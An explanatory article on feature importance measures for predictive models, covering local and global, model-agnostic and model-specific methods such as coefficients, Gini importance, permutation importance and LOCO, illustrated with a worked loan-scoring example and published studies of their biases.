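# Local and Global, Model-Agnostic and Model-Specific Measures of Feature Importance

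## What do local, global, model-agnostic and model-specific mean?

A feature importance measure scores how much each input to a predictive model matters. Lenders, doctors and scientists work with models that have dozens or thousands of inputs, and few of those models are simple enough for a person to follow. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many importance measures, which they usually sort by two distinctions. A *local* measure scores the inputs for one prediction, while a *global* measure scores them for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A *model-specific* measure needs access to the internals of one family of models. A *model-agnostic* measure needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model.

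### Models, features and loss

A predictive model is a rule that takes in some values and returns an output, called the *prediction*. Each input variable is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income, a pixel of a photograph, or a word in a review. In machine learning, a training procedure picks the rule from a large class of candidates so that its predictions come close to the known outcomes of past cases. The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the squared error. If a model predicts 640 and the true value is 620, the error is 20 and the loss is 400. The average loss over cases not used in training estimates how well the model will do on new ones.

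An invented model for scoring loan applicants is small enough to check by hand. It has two features. Income, written s, is +1 for an applicant who earns more than the median and −1 for one who earns less, and the two values are equally likely. Bankruptcy, written b, is 1 for the 2% of applicants who have one on record and 0 for everybody else. The features are independent, so a bankruptcy is as common above the median income as below it. The model is

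score = 600 + 40s − 200b

Applicants without a bankruptcy get a score of 640 or 560, depending on income, and each of these two groups makes up 49% of all applicants. Applicants with a bankruptcy get 440 or 360, and each of these groups makes up 1%. The mean score is 596.

### Importance and effect

*Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature effects from feature importance. A feature *effect* is the direction and size of the change in the prediction as the feature changes, given as a signed number or a curve. Feature *importance* is how much the feature matters to the model's behaviour, usually given as a single number for ranking.

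A feature with no average effect can still be important. In *Variable Importance Plots*, Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) use simulated data in which one of ten features, x₃, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and adds 20(x₃ − 0.5)² to the outcome. As x₃ grows, its contribution falls from 5 to 0 and then climbs back to 5, so its average slope is zero. They trained a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no splits), and its built-in importance score for x₃ was 22.5, compared with about 1 or less for the five features that had no influence on the outcome. The score does not show that the curve is U-shaped.

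Usage is looser than these definitions. Scholbeck and colleagues classify Shapley values, which give each feature a signed share of one prediction, as effects. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) lists them under feature importance, and this wider usage is now common.

"Matters" also has more than one meaning. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) separates the *sensitivity* of the output to a feature from the feature's *predictiveness*. If a model relies on a meaningless serial number, its output changes sharply when the number changes, but its predictions would be no worse, and perhaps better, if the number had no influence. The paper calls its method the only local one based on predictiveness. That seems too strong, since Scholbeck and colleagues describe a 2018 technique by Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl that plots the change in loss for a single observation.

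Predictiveness can mean two things. *Remembering Leo Breiman* points out that a variable might count as important because it predicts the outcome well by itself, or because the other predictors do worse without it. For example, two thermometers in the same room may each predict the outcome well, but either can be dropped because the other gives the same information. Statisticians had argued over such choices in linear regression for decades when *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviewed the proposals and concluded that none had a convincing theoretical basis. An importance score is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of what it measures.

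### Readable models and post-hoc measures

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of the statistician Christoph Molnar's online textbook, calls a model interpretable by design when its training procedure is limited to rules that a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression. The loan model is of this type because its weights are visible. A *post-hoc* method is applied after training and doesn't change the model. Random forests and neural networks (models built from layers of weighted sums) generally need a post-hoc method.

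The division concerns where the understanding comes from, and an analyst can use both sources. Molnar's earlier chapter, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, gives the example of a post-hoc importance score for a decision tree. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) notes that a supposedly readable model with many rules or parameters can become as opaque as any other, and may then need post-hoc methods. Even a short formula doesn't settle how its features rank, because the analyst still has to decide how to compare a large weight on a rare feature with a small weight on a common one.

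### Local and global

A local measure takes a model f and a single input x, and returns a score φⱼ(f, x) for each feature j. A global measure takes the model and a dataset or input distribution D, and returns a score Φⱼ(f, D) for each feature. Two applicants can therefore get different local scores for income from the same model, but income has only one global score for a given D.

The loan applicant with low income and a bankruptcy scores 360, which is 236 points below the mean of 596. An *attribution* is a local score that gives each feature its share of such a gap. The mean is the *reference* here, or point of comparison, and a different reference would give a different gap to divide. A global measure summarizes how the model behaves across all applicants, whether they score 640, 560, 440 or 360.

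*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) shows what condensing feature importance over a whole dataset can lose. In its toy problem, a classifier (a model that predicts a category) uses two coordinates to recognise points that belong to a triangle. Over the whole dataset, both coordinates are equally important. Near the triangle's slanted side, both contribute to the classification, but along either of the other two sides, the classification depends almost completely on one coordinate.

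Their second example is a classifier that separates the iris species *Iris versicolor* from two others. Petal size is decisive in both comparisons, but *Iris setosa* has smaller petals and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. An average of signed local scores could therefore be close to zero for a feature that decides most classifications.

An explanation can also cover a group of inputs, such as all applicants under thirty. Molnar's chapter *Scope of Interpretability* gives two ways to do this. One is to treat the group as if it were the full dataset and use a global method. The other is to compute a local explanation for each member and then list or combine the results. Local explanations can also be combined across a full dataset. Gan and colleagues, for example, compute global scores by summing local scores over every case in the training data. Getting local scores from global ones is harder,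 because a sum alone doesn't show the individual scores that were added.

### Model-agnostic and model-specific

The other distinction is about which information from the model a measure can use. A model-agnostic measure uses only the outputs the model produces for whatever inputs the analyst chooses. A model-specific measure uses parts that only some models have, such as the weights of a regression, the splits of a tree or the gradients of a neural network (the slopes of its output with respect to its inputs, which software computes by working backwards through the layers).

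So the label belongs to the procedure and not to the quantity that comes out. Take the slope of the output with respect to feature j. In a neural network the gradient supplies it directly. In a sealed box, two predictions give a good approximation,

[f(x with xⱼ + h) − f(x with xⱼ − h)] / 2h

for some small step h. Scholbeck and colleagues accordingly treat this slope as a model-agnostic tool, while Gan and colleagues class saliency maps, which use the gradients of an image model to mark the pixels that matter most, as model-specific.

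The main benefit of access to a model's internals is speed. *Alike Parts* (2026) contrasts Tree Interpreter, which is fast because it uses the structure of tree-based models, with LIME and Kernel SHAP, two model-agnostic methods that are very slow because they have to learn everything from altered inputs. *Transparent AI* (2025) adds that model-specific techniques are generally more precise. That is plausible where an exact calculation replaces an estimate from samples, but the exact number may not measure what the reader wants to know.

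Model-agnostic methods look very different from one another on paper. Molnar's textbook nevertheless describes them all by one recipe, which he developed with Scholbeck and colleagues. For the importance of bankruptcy in the loan model, it could run as follows:

1. *Sample.* Take the records of 1,000 applicants.
2. *Intervene.* Change the data, for instance by shuffling the bankruptcy column so that each applicant receives the entry of another at random.
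3. *Predict.* Run the model on the altered records.
4. *Aggregate.* Boil the new predictions down to a result, such as the rise in average loss compared with the original records.

This version is called *permutation importance*. Other choices at steps 2 and 4 give other measures. If the analyst sets bankruptcy to 0 for all 1,000 applicants, then to 1 for all of them, and averages the scores each time, the result is a feature effect called partial dependence. LIME matches the recipe less obviously, because its last step fits a small, readable model, called a *surrogate*, to the predictions near one input. Scholbeck and colleagues count this fitting as a form of aggregation.

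Step 3 of the recipe requires a finished model, so model-agnostic methods are always post-hoc. Step 2 can produce combinations of values that no real case has, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage. The loan model doesn't have this problem, because its features are independent and all four combinations occur.

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for treating a model as a black box, which means explaining it without looking inside. A team that replaces its model can then keep the same form of explanation and compare the old model with the new one in the same terms. As an example, they explained two sentiment classifiers' classifications of the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier was a simple regression on single words, and the other was a neural network that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers. Both explanations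 were weights on the words. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" each received a positive weight, because only the two together made the sentence favourable. They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

### The four kinds

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of measure.

| | Model-specific | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | *Which features carry the most weight in the fitted parts of this model?* Regression coefficients, Gini importance | *How much do the model's predictions, over the whole dataset, depend on this feature?* Permutation importance, leave-one-feature-out, SAGE |
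| **Local** | *Going by the model's internals, which features account for this prediction?* Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, Tree SHAP | *Going by its responses to altered inputs, which features account for this prediction?* LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion |

Gini importance adds up how much the splits on a feature improve the trees of a random forest. Leave-one-feature-out retrains the model without the feature and records the rise in loss. Integrated Gradients sums slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual input. Occlusion blanks out part of the input and measures how the output changes.

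Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and SAGE are all based on the *Shapley value*, a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. They are in three different boxes because the table sorts measures by what they explain and what they need, not by mathematical idea. Kernel SHAP works from outputs, and Tree SHAP works from the structure of trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that SAGE replaces the single prediction with the model's predictive performance over the whole distribution.

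Methods are spread unevenly across the four categories. Of the fourteen that Gan and colleagues listed for their study, six were global and model-specific, five were local and model-specific, two were local and model-agnostic, and only one, permutation importance, was global and model-agnostic.

### Where the distinctions came from

Importance scores existed before the terms used to classify them. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), trace the field back to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre at the start of the nineteenth century. Grömping reports that by 1989 a literature survey had found studies of relative importance in fields as different as chemistry, banking and political science. Researchers introduced an importance score for decision trees in the 1980s and one for random forests in 2001. All these measures were global, and most applied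 to only one family of models.

A measure can change from model-specific to model-agnostic, as permutation importance did. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 as a tool for random forests. In 2018 Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici described a version that uses the same shuffling but works for any model.

Local explanation came later. Baehrens and colleagues complained in 2009 that existing methods gave only an "ensemble view" of all the training cases together, and that decision trees alone could explain an individual decision. Interest grew quickly around 2015, a few years after deep neural networks began winning image-recognition contests. LIME appeared in 2016, and SHAP, the family that includes Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, in 2017.

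Surveys then turned working habits into a standard scheme. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and already described access to internals and locality as well-known aspects of a method. Speith compared eleven papers with taxonomies from 2019 to 2021 and found that they had only three distinctions in common: whether the explanation comes from the model's design or is produced after training, whether it is model-agnostic or model-specific, and whether it is local or global. The scheme had early critics. For example, Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the local–global distinction but replaced the model-agnostic/model-specific one. Newcomers still learn the scheme, in medicine from *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*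 (2025) and in network engineering from the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026).

### A question for the loan model

Even though we know the loan model's two weights, its four possible scores and exactly how often each score occurs, it isn't obvious which of its two features matters more. A bankruptcy lowers an applicant's score by 200 points, while a difference in income changes it by only 80. But 98 in 100 applicants have no bankruptcy, and their scores are either 640 or 560, depending only on income.

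## What do coefficients and tree-based scores say about a whole model?

The simplest global, model-specific measure is a coefficient, the weight on a feature in a linear regression. In the loan model, the coefficients are 40 for income and −200 for bankruptcy, so bankruptcy ranks first by size. But a coefficient is measured in points per unit of the feature, so its size depends on the unit chosen.

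### Coefficients, units and rarity

If the lender codes income as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the model becomes

score = 560 + 80s − 200b

Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the coefficient of income has doubled. The usual remedy is the *standardised coefficient*, which is the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of its values from their mean). In the original coding, the standard deviation of income is 1. For a yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in a share p of cases, it is √(p(1 − p)), which for bankruptcy is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. The standardised coefficients are therefore 40 for income and 28 for bankruptcy in absolute value, so income ranks first. The new coding of income also gives 80 × 0.5 = 40, so the standardised coefficient does not depend on the unit.

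The ranking now depends instead on how rare bankruptcies are. If 10% of applicants had a bankruptcy, the standardised coefficient for bankruptcy would be 60, compared with 40 for income. Bankruptcy overtakes income at about 4.2%, even though the model is the same and only the pool of applicants differs. Because the features are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of the squared standardised coefficients. At the actual 2%, that is 1,600 + 784 = 2,384, and income accounts for 67% of it.

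Standardising doesn't help with features that duplicate each other. If two thermometers in a room always agree, a model with weights 10 and 0 on their readings makes exactly the same predictions as one with weights 5 and 5, or 30 and −20. Linear coefficients also capture only straight-line relationships. A linear regression on Greenwell and Boehmke's simulated data would put a weight near zero on x₃, whose influence is U-shaped.

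### Impurity importance in trees and forests

A decision tree has splits instead of coefficients. Training starts with all the cases in one group, or *node*. The procedure tries the features and their possible cuts, keeps the split that makes the outcomes within the two new nodes most alike, and then repeats the search inside each of them. *Impurity* is a number for how mixed the outcomes in a node are. For a yes-or-no outcome with a share p of yeses, the Gini impurity is

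1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

It is 0 when all the outcomes agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. For a numerical outcome the usual impurity is the variance.

Take a node with 100 loans, 40 of which ended in default. Its impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A split on income sends 50 loans with 35 defaults to one side and 50 loans with 5 defaults to the other. The two sides have impurities of 0.42 and 0.18, which average 0.30, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.18.

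A feature's importance is the total of such decreases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, give the standard formula, which works as follows:

1. Compute the decrease in impurity for every split in a tree.
2. Multiply it by the share of the training cases that reach the node. If the 100 loans are the whole training set, the split above counts for 0.18. If they are 100 out of 1,000, it counts for 0.018.
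3. Add up the results for all splits on the same feature.
4. Average these sums over all the trees in the forest.

In symbols, with T trees, n training cases and nₜ of them in node t,

importance of feature j = (1/T) × Σ (nₜ/n) × [impurity of t − average impurity of its two branches]

where the sum runs over every node, in every tree, that splits on j, and the average weights each branch by its size. The result is the *mean decrease in impurity*, or MDI. With Gini impurity it also goes by the name Gini importance. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide of that Python library, the software rescales the scores so that they sum to 1.

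Suppose a tree learns to reproduce the loan model's scores from a large set of applicants. The best first split, on income, lowers the variance from 2,384 to 784. Splitting each half on bankruptcy then removes the remaining 784. The importance scores are 1,600 for income and 784 for bankruptcy, or 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling. These are the squares of the standardised coefficients, so the tree and the regression agree here.

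### Split counts and gain in boosted trees

Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. XGBoost, a popular library for it, offers several importance scores. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library for explaining models, lists three: *weight*, the number of splits on a feature; *gain*, the average improvement per split; and *cover*, which averages how much of the data the splits handle. Stack Abuse's *Get Feature Importance from XGBRegressor with XGBoost*, a tutorial, adds *total gain*, the sum of the improvements. Even on the three-split loan tree, with the size-weighted fall in variance as the gain, these scores disagree:

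| Score | Income | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 |
| Average gain per split | 1,600 | 392 |
| Total gain | 1,600 | 784 |

Split count ranks bankruptcy first only because the tree has to split on it twice, once in each half. A chart titled "XGBoost importance" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the type of importance.

Total gain can also mislead, because it depends on the order of the splits. Suppose a different lender adds 80 points only for applicants with both a high income and a long-held job, and all four combinations are equally common. The two features play identical roles, but if the tree splits on income first, income scores 400 and the job scores 800. If the lender then adds another 10 points for a long-held job at any income, the job matters more than before. The best first split is now on the job, so its score falls to 625 while that of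 income rises to 800. Li and colleagues report that Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed in 2018 that impurity scores and split counts can both fall when a feature matters more, and proposed Tree SHAP as a remedy. The effect is weaker in a forest whose trees start from different features.

### The bias towards features with many values

The best-known flaw of impurity importance is that it overrates features with many distinct values. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated this on simulated datasets of 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the features was related to the outcome, so their average scores over 1,000 runs should have been equal, but Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and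 those with many categories. Split counts had a milder form of the same bias.

In the second experiment, only the two-category feature affected the outcome. At the strongest setting, the chance of a yes was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Even then, the feature's average Gini importance was only slightly higher than in the first experiment, and the useless features with many values still outscored it.

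The bias comes mainly from the search for the best cut. There is one way to divide two categories into two groups, but there are 7 ways to divide four and 524,287 ways to divide twenty. A continuous feature with 120 different values allows 119 cuts. The more cuts there are to try, the better the best one looks by chance. Strobl and colleagues traced a smaller part of the bias to the bootstrap, the usual practice of training each tree on a sample drawn with replacement. Some cases then appear two or three times and others not at all, which exaggerates chance associations, especially in categories with few cases. The bias also made the forest less accurate. In the second experiment, it misclassified 40% of new cases, compared with 34% for a corrected forest and the 30% that a perfect model would have misclassified.

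More data doesn't remove the bias towards features with many possible splits. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, analysed an outcome that is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two features contribute equally, but in a fully grown tree the continuous feature's share of the importance tends towards 2/3 as the dataset grows, and the two-valued feature's towards 1/3. After one split on the two-valued feature, it is constant in each branch, so all the later splits there, including the ones that only fit noise, have to use the continuous feature.

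Suppose the tree for the loan data learns from real outcomes that scatter around the model's scores with a standard deviation of 50, and the records include a meaningless serial number. By the same argument, a fully grown tree on a large dataset would score the serial number above both real features. Income would get about 1,600, bankruptcy about 784 and the serial number about 2,500, which is the entire variance of the noise.

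### Why scoring on the training data makes it worse

Splits on the serial number would not improve predictions for new applicants. They look useful because impurity importance measures each split on the same cases that the training procedure used to choose it. On those cases, a split can never raise the impurity, so each additional split either raises a feature's score or leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues note that even if every feature is noise, the scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome when the tree grows until each final node, or *leaf*, contains only cases with the same outcome.

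They also proved that the expected total score of irrelevant features has an upper limit proportional to d × log(np)/m, where d is the maximum depth of the trees, n the number of cases, p the number of features and m the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf. Deep trees with small leaves are therefore the most prone to giving irrelevant features high scores, and random forests normally consist of such trees.

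scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* shows the effect on passenger records from the Titanic. Its example adds a column of random numbers and trains a forest to predict who survived. The forest is right about every passenger in the training data and 81% of those outside it. Impurity importance ranks the random numbers among the most important features.

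### Corrections

Strobl and colleagues changed how the trees choose their splits. Their recommended software, cforest, tests each feature for an association with the outcome, adjusting for its number of categories, before it looks for a split point. This, combined with sampling without replacement, removed the bias in their simulations. It was also slower, taking 4.82 seconds on a dataset of 876 cases, compared with 0.18 seconds for an ordinary forest.

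Other researchers kept the trees and changed the score. One approach adds columns known to be useless and measures how much importance they receive. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presented a correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original score, and the R package ranger includes it.

Another idea is to use the *out-of-bag* cases, those that a given tree did not train on. Recomputing the impurity decreases on them hardly helps, because a decrease is almost always positive there too. Li and colleagues instead multiply each feature's contribution to the tree's prediction by the actual outcome and average over the out-of-bag cases, so that lucky and unlucky splits can cancel. They tested this on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 features, of which the five relevant ones had few distinct values. They measured the chance that a relevant feature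 outscores an irrelevant one, which is 0.5 under random guessing. For deep classification trees, this chance was 0.12 with ordinary impurity importance and 0.76 with the corrected score. Requiring at least 100 cases in each leaf raised the chance for ordinary importance to 0.63. In a very noisy regression version with deep trees, though, the chance was only 0.52 with the corrected score.

This method uses the contributions that Tree Interpreter reports for single predictions. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) also connects the out-of-bag corrections with local explanation.

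Li and Melikechi change the data rather than the trees or the score. They add a tiny random number to every categorical value, so that a yes-or-no feature has as many possible cuts as a continuous one. In simulations with 25 features of each type, this raised the chance of ranking a relevant feature above an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94 in the simplest setting. Prediction errors on 51 real datasets stayed about the same. In data on 306 bladder cancer patients with 425 features, cancer stage, a well-established predictor of survival, had a median rank of 36 without the noise and ranked first with it, while cforest ranked it about 40th. Scores from XGBoost had less bias to begin with, and the noise did not improve their rankings.

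This remedy evens out the competition between features, but useless ones still receive positive scores, so an analyst who wants a list of relevant features also needs a cut-off. On German credit records, Li and Melikechi added a shuffled copy of each of the 20 features and applied a selection procedure meant to keep false discoveries to 10%. The procedure picked an average of 6.7 shuffled copies with ordinary forest scores and none with the added noise.

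Correlated features need separate treatment, because a forest may split on either of two near-duplicates and so divide the importance between them. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) removes the features correlated with the one being scored, or scores them as a group. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reweights the cases at each node to make the feature being scored independent of the others. Global SHAP scores for trees, which use Shapley values, can also have the older bias towards features with many values, according to evidence cited in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026).

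### What the software documentation advises

scikit-learn warns in its user guide that impurity scores come from the training data and favour features with many unique values. It recommends permutation importance, which it describes as free of both flaws. That is a little too generous, since Strobl and colleagues found that permutation scores in ordinary forests were right on average but much more erratic for features with many categories.

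Scikit-learn forests nevertheless use impurity importance by default. Neither the release notes for *Version 1.9* (2026) nor the November development notes for *Version 1.10* (2026) list a corrected score for forests. Version 1.10 will let forests split categories into arbitrary groups, whereas earlier versions had to treat categories as ordered numbers. A feature with ten categories would then allow 511 splits instead of 9, which could well strengthen the bias.

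According to an older example in scikit-learn's documentation, on recognising faces from pixels, the plain score is acceptable when all the features are ordered numbers and the analyst only wants to know what the forest learned from its training set.

### What these measures can be used for

Coefficients and impurity scores take almost no extra computation because they are by-products of training. They also need no extra data, which helps when cases are scarce, and they describe what this particular model uses. A high score for the serial number shows that the forest splits on it, even though it is a poor guide to who repays. A lender would want to know that before using the forest.

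Impurity scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a bankruptcy raises or lowers the model's output. Once rescaled to sum to 1, they also don't show how good the model is, because the scores of useless and accurate forests have the same total. They can't be used to rank features across different families of models either. A neural network has no splits, and each input usually feeds into many weights, so the network has no built-in equivalent of Gini importance. To compare it with a forest, an analyst needs a quantity that both models have, such as their loss on the same test data.

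## What does shuffling or removing a feature say about a whole model?

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a model's loss when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across the cases, as in the earlier four-step example with the bankruptcy column. The analyst doesn't retrain the model, and usually averages the rise over several shuffles. For a trained model f, a feature j and one shuffle of n cases,

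importance of feature j = (1/n) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

where L is the loss, yᵢ is the outcome of case i, and xᵢ′ is case i with its value of feature j after the shuffle. Shuffling preserves the feature's own distribution. In the loan data, 2% of applicants still have a bankruptcy afterwards, but mostly the wrong ones.

Suppose again that real outcomes equal the loan model's scores plus random noise with a standard deviation of 50. The average squared error is then 2,500. Shuffling income gives half of the applicants an income from the other side of the median, which moves their predictions by 80 points. The noise is unrelated to the shuffle, so the error rises by ½ × 80² = 3,200. Shuffling bankruptcy changes an applicant's entry with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and each change moves the prediction by 200 points. The error rises by 0.0392 × 200² = 1,568, so income ranks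 first.

A feature's importance score can also be negative. If a faulty model added 200 points for a bankruptcy instead of subtracting them, shuffling the bankruptcy column would lower the loss by 1,568, because random entries would cause less error than the true ones.

### From random forests to any model

Breiman's 2001 version shuffled a feature among the out-of-bag cases of each tree, recorded the rise in error and averaged it over the forest. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead, so the calculation no longer depends on trees.

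They also replace the single random shuffle with every possible pairing of one case's feature value with another case's remaining data. This removes the randomness, but requires 999,000 predictions for 1,000 applicants. An alternative is to divide the data in half and swap the feature's values between the halves, which requires only 1,000 predictions.

Their main definition is the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before. For the loan model, this ratio is 5,700/2,500 = 2.28 for income, 4,068/2,500 = 1.63 for bankruptcy, and 1 for a feature that the model ignores. The ratio has no unit, but it depends on how noisy the outcomes are. With half as much noise, the ratio for income would be 6.12, while the difference would still be 3,200.

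### Refitting without the feature

*Leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO), as statisticians call leave-one-feature-out, trains a new model without the feature and compares its loss with the original model's. Without income, the best model for the loan data is 600 − 200b, and its loss is 1,600 higher than the full model's. Without bankruptcy, the best model is 596 + 40s. It is off by an extra 4 points for the 98% of applicants with no bankruptcy and by an extra 196 points for the other 2%, so its loss is 0.98 × 4² + 0.02 × 196² = 784 higher.

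Both figures are exactly half the permutation scores. The refitted model in effect gives every applicant the average income, so its extra error is how far the applicant's income is from that average. The shuffled model uses the income of a random other applicant, which is typically just as far from the average. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add to 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200.

The factor of two also holds for nonlinear models. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model predicts perfectly and a feature is independent of the others, the feature's permutation importance under squared error is twice its *total Sobol index*, the average variance that remains in the output when all the other features stay fixed. LOCO estimates the index itself, as Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026)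 note in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*. The ratio between permutation importance and LOCO can differ with another loss.

Refitting also changes what is measured. Fisher and colleagues point out that LOCO compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call the result *algorithm reliance* because the two models share a training procedure. Refitting is also slow, since a dataset with 50 features requires 50 extra rounds of training.

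### Correlated features and off-data inputs

Suppose the lender records income from both the application form and tax records, and the two entries always agree. As with the two thermometers, models with weights of 40 and 0, 20 and 20, or 140 and −100 on the two entries all make the same predictions. LOCO gives each entry a score of 0 in every case, because a model refitted without it can use the other. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, object that refitting can make two strong predictors look unimportant.

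The permutation scores of the two entries are 3,200 and 0 in the first model, 800 and 800 in the second, and 39,200 and 20,000 in the third. The third model's permutation scores are so large because shuffling creates applicants with a high income in one column and a low income in the other. No such applicant exists, but the model could give one with no bankruptcy a score of 840. These combinations are *off-data inputs*, and shuffling produces them whenever features depend on each other.

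Training can produce a milder version of the third model. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear model to simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model contained 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to zero for every unshuffled case. Shuffling either feature stopped the two parts from cancelling, so both features received a positive permutation score.

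*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men about as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so these predictions depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

They measured the consequences on simulated data with a known ranking of features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on datasets of 2,000 cases. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three types of model. They then gave two of the features with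 weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. The ranking stayed correct for linear regression, but for forests and neural networks the correlated pair ranked above the other three features with weight 1, and often above the one with weight 1.2.

In a variation, the correlated pair had weights of only 0.8, and the datasets ranged from 100 to 5,000 cases. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

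A smaller experiment shows how shuffling can make an irrelevant feature look important to a forest. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Each forest was trained on 200 cases, and close to those cases its predictions followed x₁. But when a shuffle combines a high x₁ with a low x₂, there are hardly any training cases nearby. Each tree still assigns the input to one of its leaves, and the cases in that leaf may have low values of both features. The prediction is then much too low, although x₁ has not changed. Shuffling x₂ therefore raises the loss, so x₂ looks important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions for inputs far from the training data varied widely from one trained network to the next.

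*Please Stop Permuting Features*, the title of the paper's first version (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), goes too far as general advice. In the team's own simulations, shuffling caused no problems when features were independent or the model was linear. The paper is also concerned with how well the scores recover the true relationship, and it sets aside audits of one fixed model. For an auditor, a score of 39,200 correctly describes what the third income model would do if the two columns no longer matched, for instance because of a data-entry error. It is a poor description of what the model does with real applicants.

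### Conditional permutation

The usual way to address the off-data problem is to replace a feature's value only with values that fit the rest of the case. *Conditional permutation importance* uses the same formula but draws the new value of feature j from its distribution given the other features. In the pregnancy example, men would keep their entry and only women could receive a different one. For the lender with two income columns, the only value that fits in either column is the one already there, so both columns score 0.

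Most real features are neither independent nor identical. Take a model that adds 40 points per unit for each of two features, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. If they are related by a straight line, the part of one feature that the other can't predict has a variance of 1 − r². Hooker and colleagues show that for a linear model, the conditional score is then about 2 × 40² × (1 − r²), and the LOCO score is half of that. Each of the two features gets these scores:

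| Measure | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 3,200 | 608 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1,600 | 304 | 0 |

Plain shuffling ignores the correlation between features, while the other two measures count only what a feature adds to the other features. A nonzero conditional score therefore also implies something different about the relationships in the data than a nonzero score from plain shuffling.

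This approach requires a second model to estimate how each feature depends on all the others. Hooker and colleagues make this point in their subtitle, "There Is No Free Variable Importance". In 2008, Strobl and colleagues used the forest itself to account for this dependence. They divided the cases into cells using each tree's cut points on the other features, then shuffled the feature only within each cell.

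Fisher and colleagues suggest a method that works with any model. An analyst predicts feature j from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still create impossible values. In their example, two features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, but some of the new values fall outside that range. They instead convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale using its ranks, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale, and convert the results back. The new values then stay within the observed range. They also have the right joint distribution with the other features, but only if the features depend on each other in the same way as jointly normal variables (a *Gaussian copula*), which is a strong condition for data with categories or hard logical limits.

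Another of their measures needs no model of the dependence. It divides a feature's range into short intervals and, for each case, compares the predictions at the two ends of the interval containing its value, so every altered input stays close to a real one. However, the result depends on the number of intervals, and the measure captures sensitivity rather than predictiveness because it doesn't use the outcomes. Borgonovo and colleagues report that, in experiments that included the ten-feature simulation, their restricted measures identified the important features much better than unrestricted ones did.

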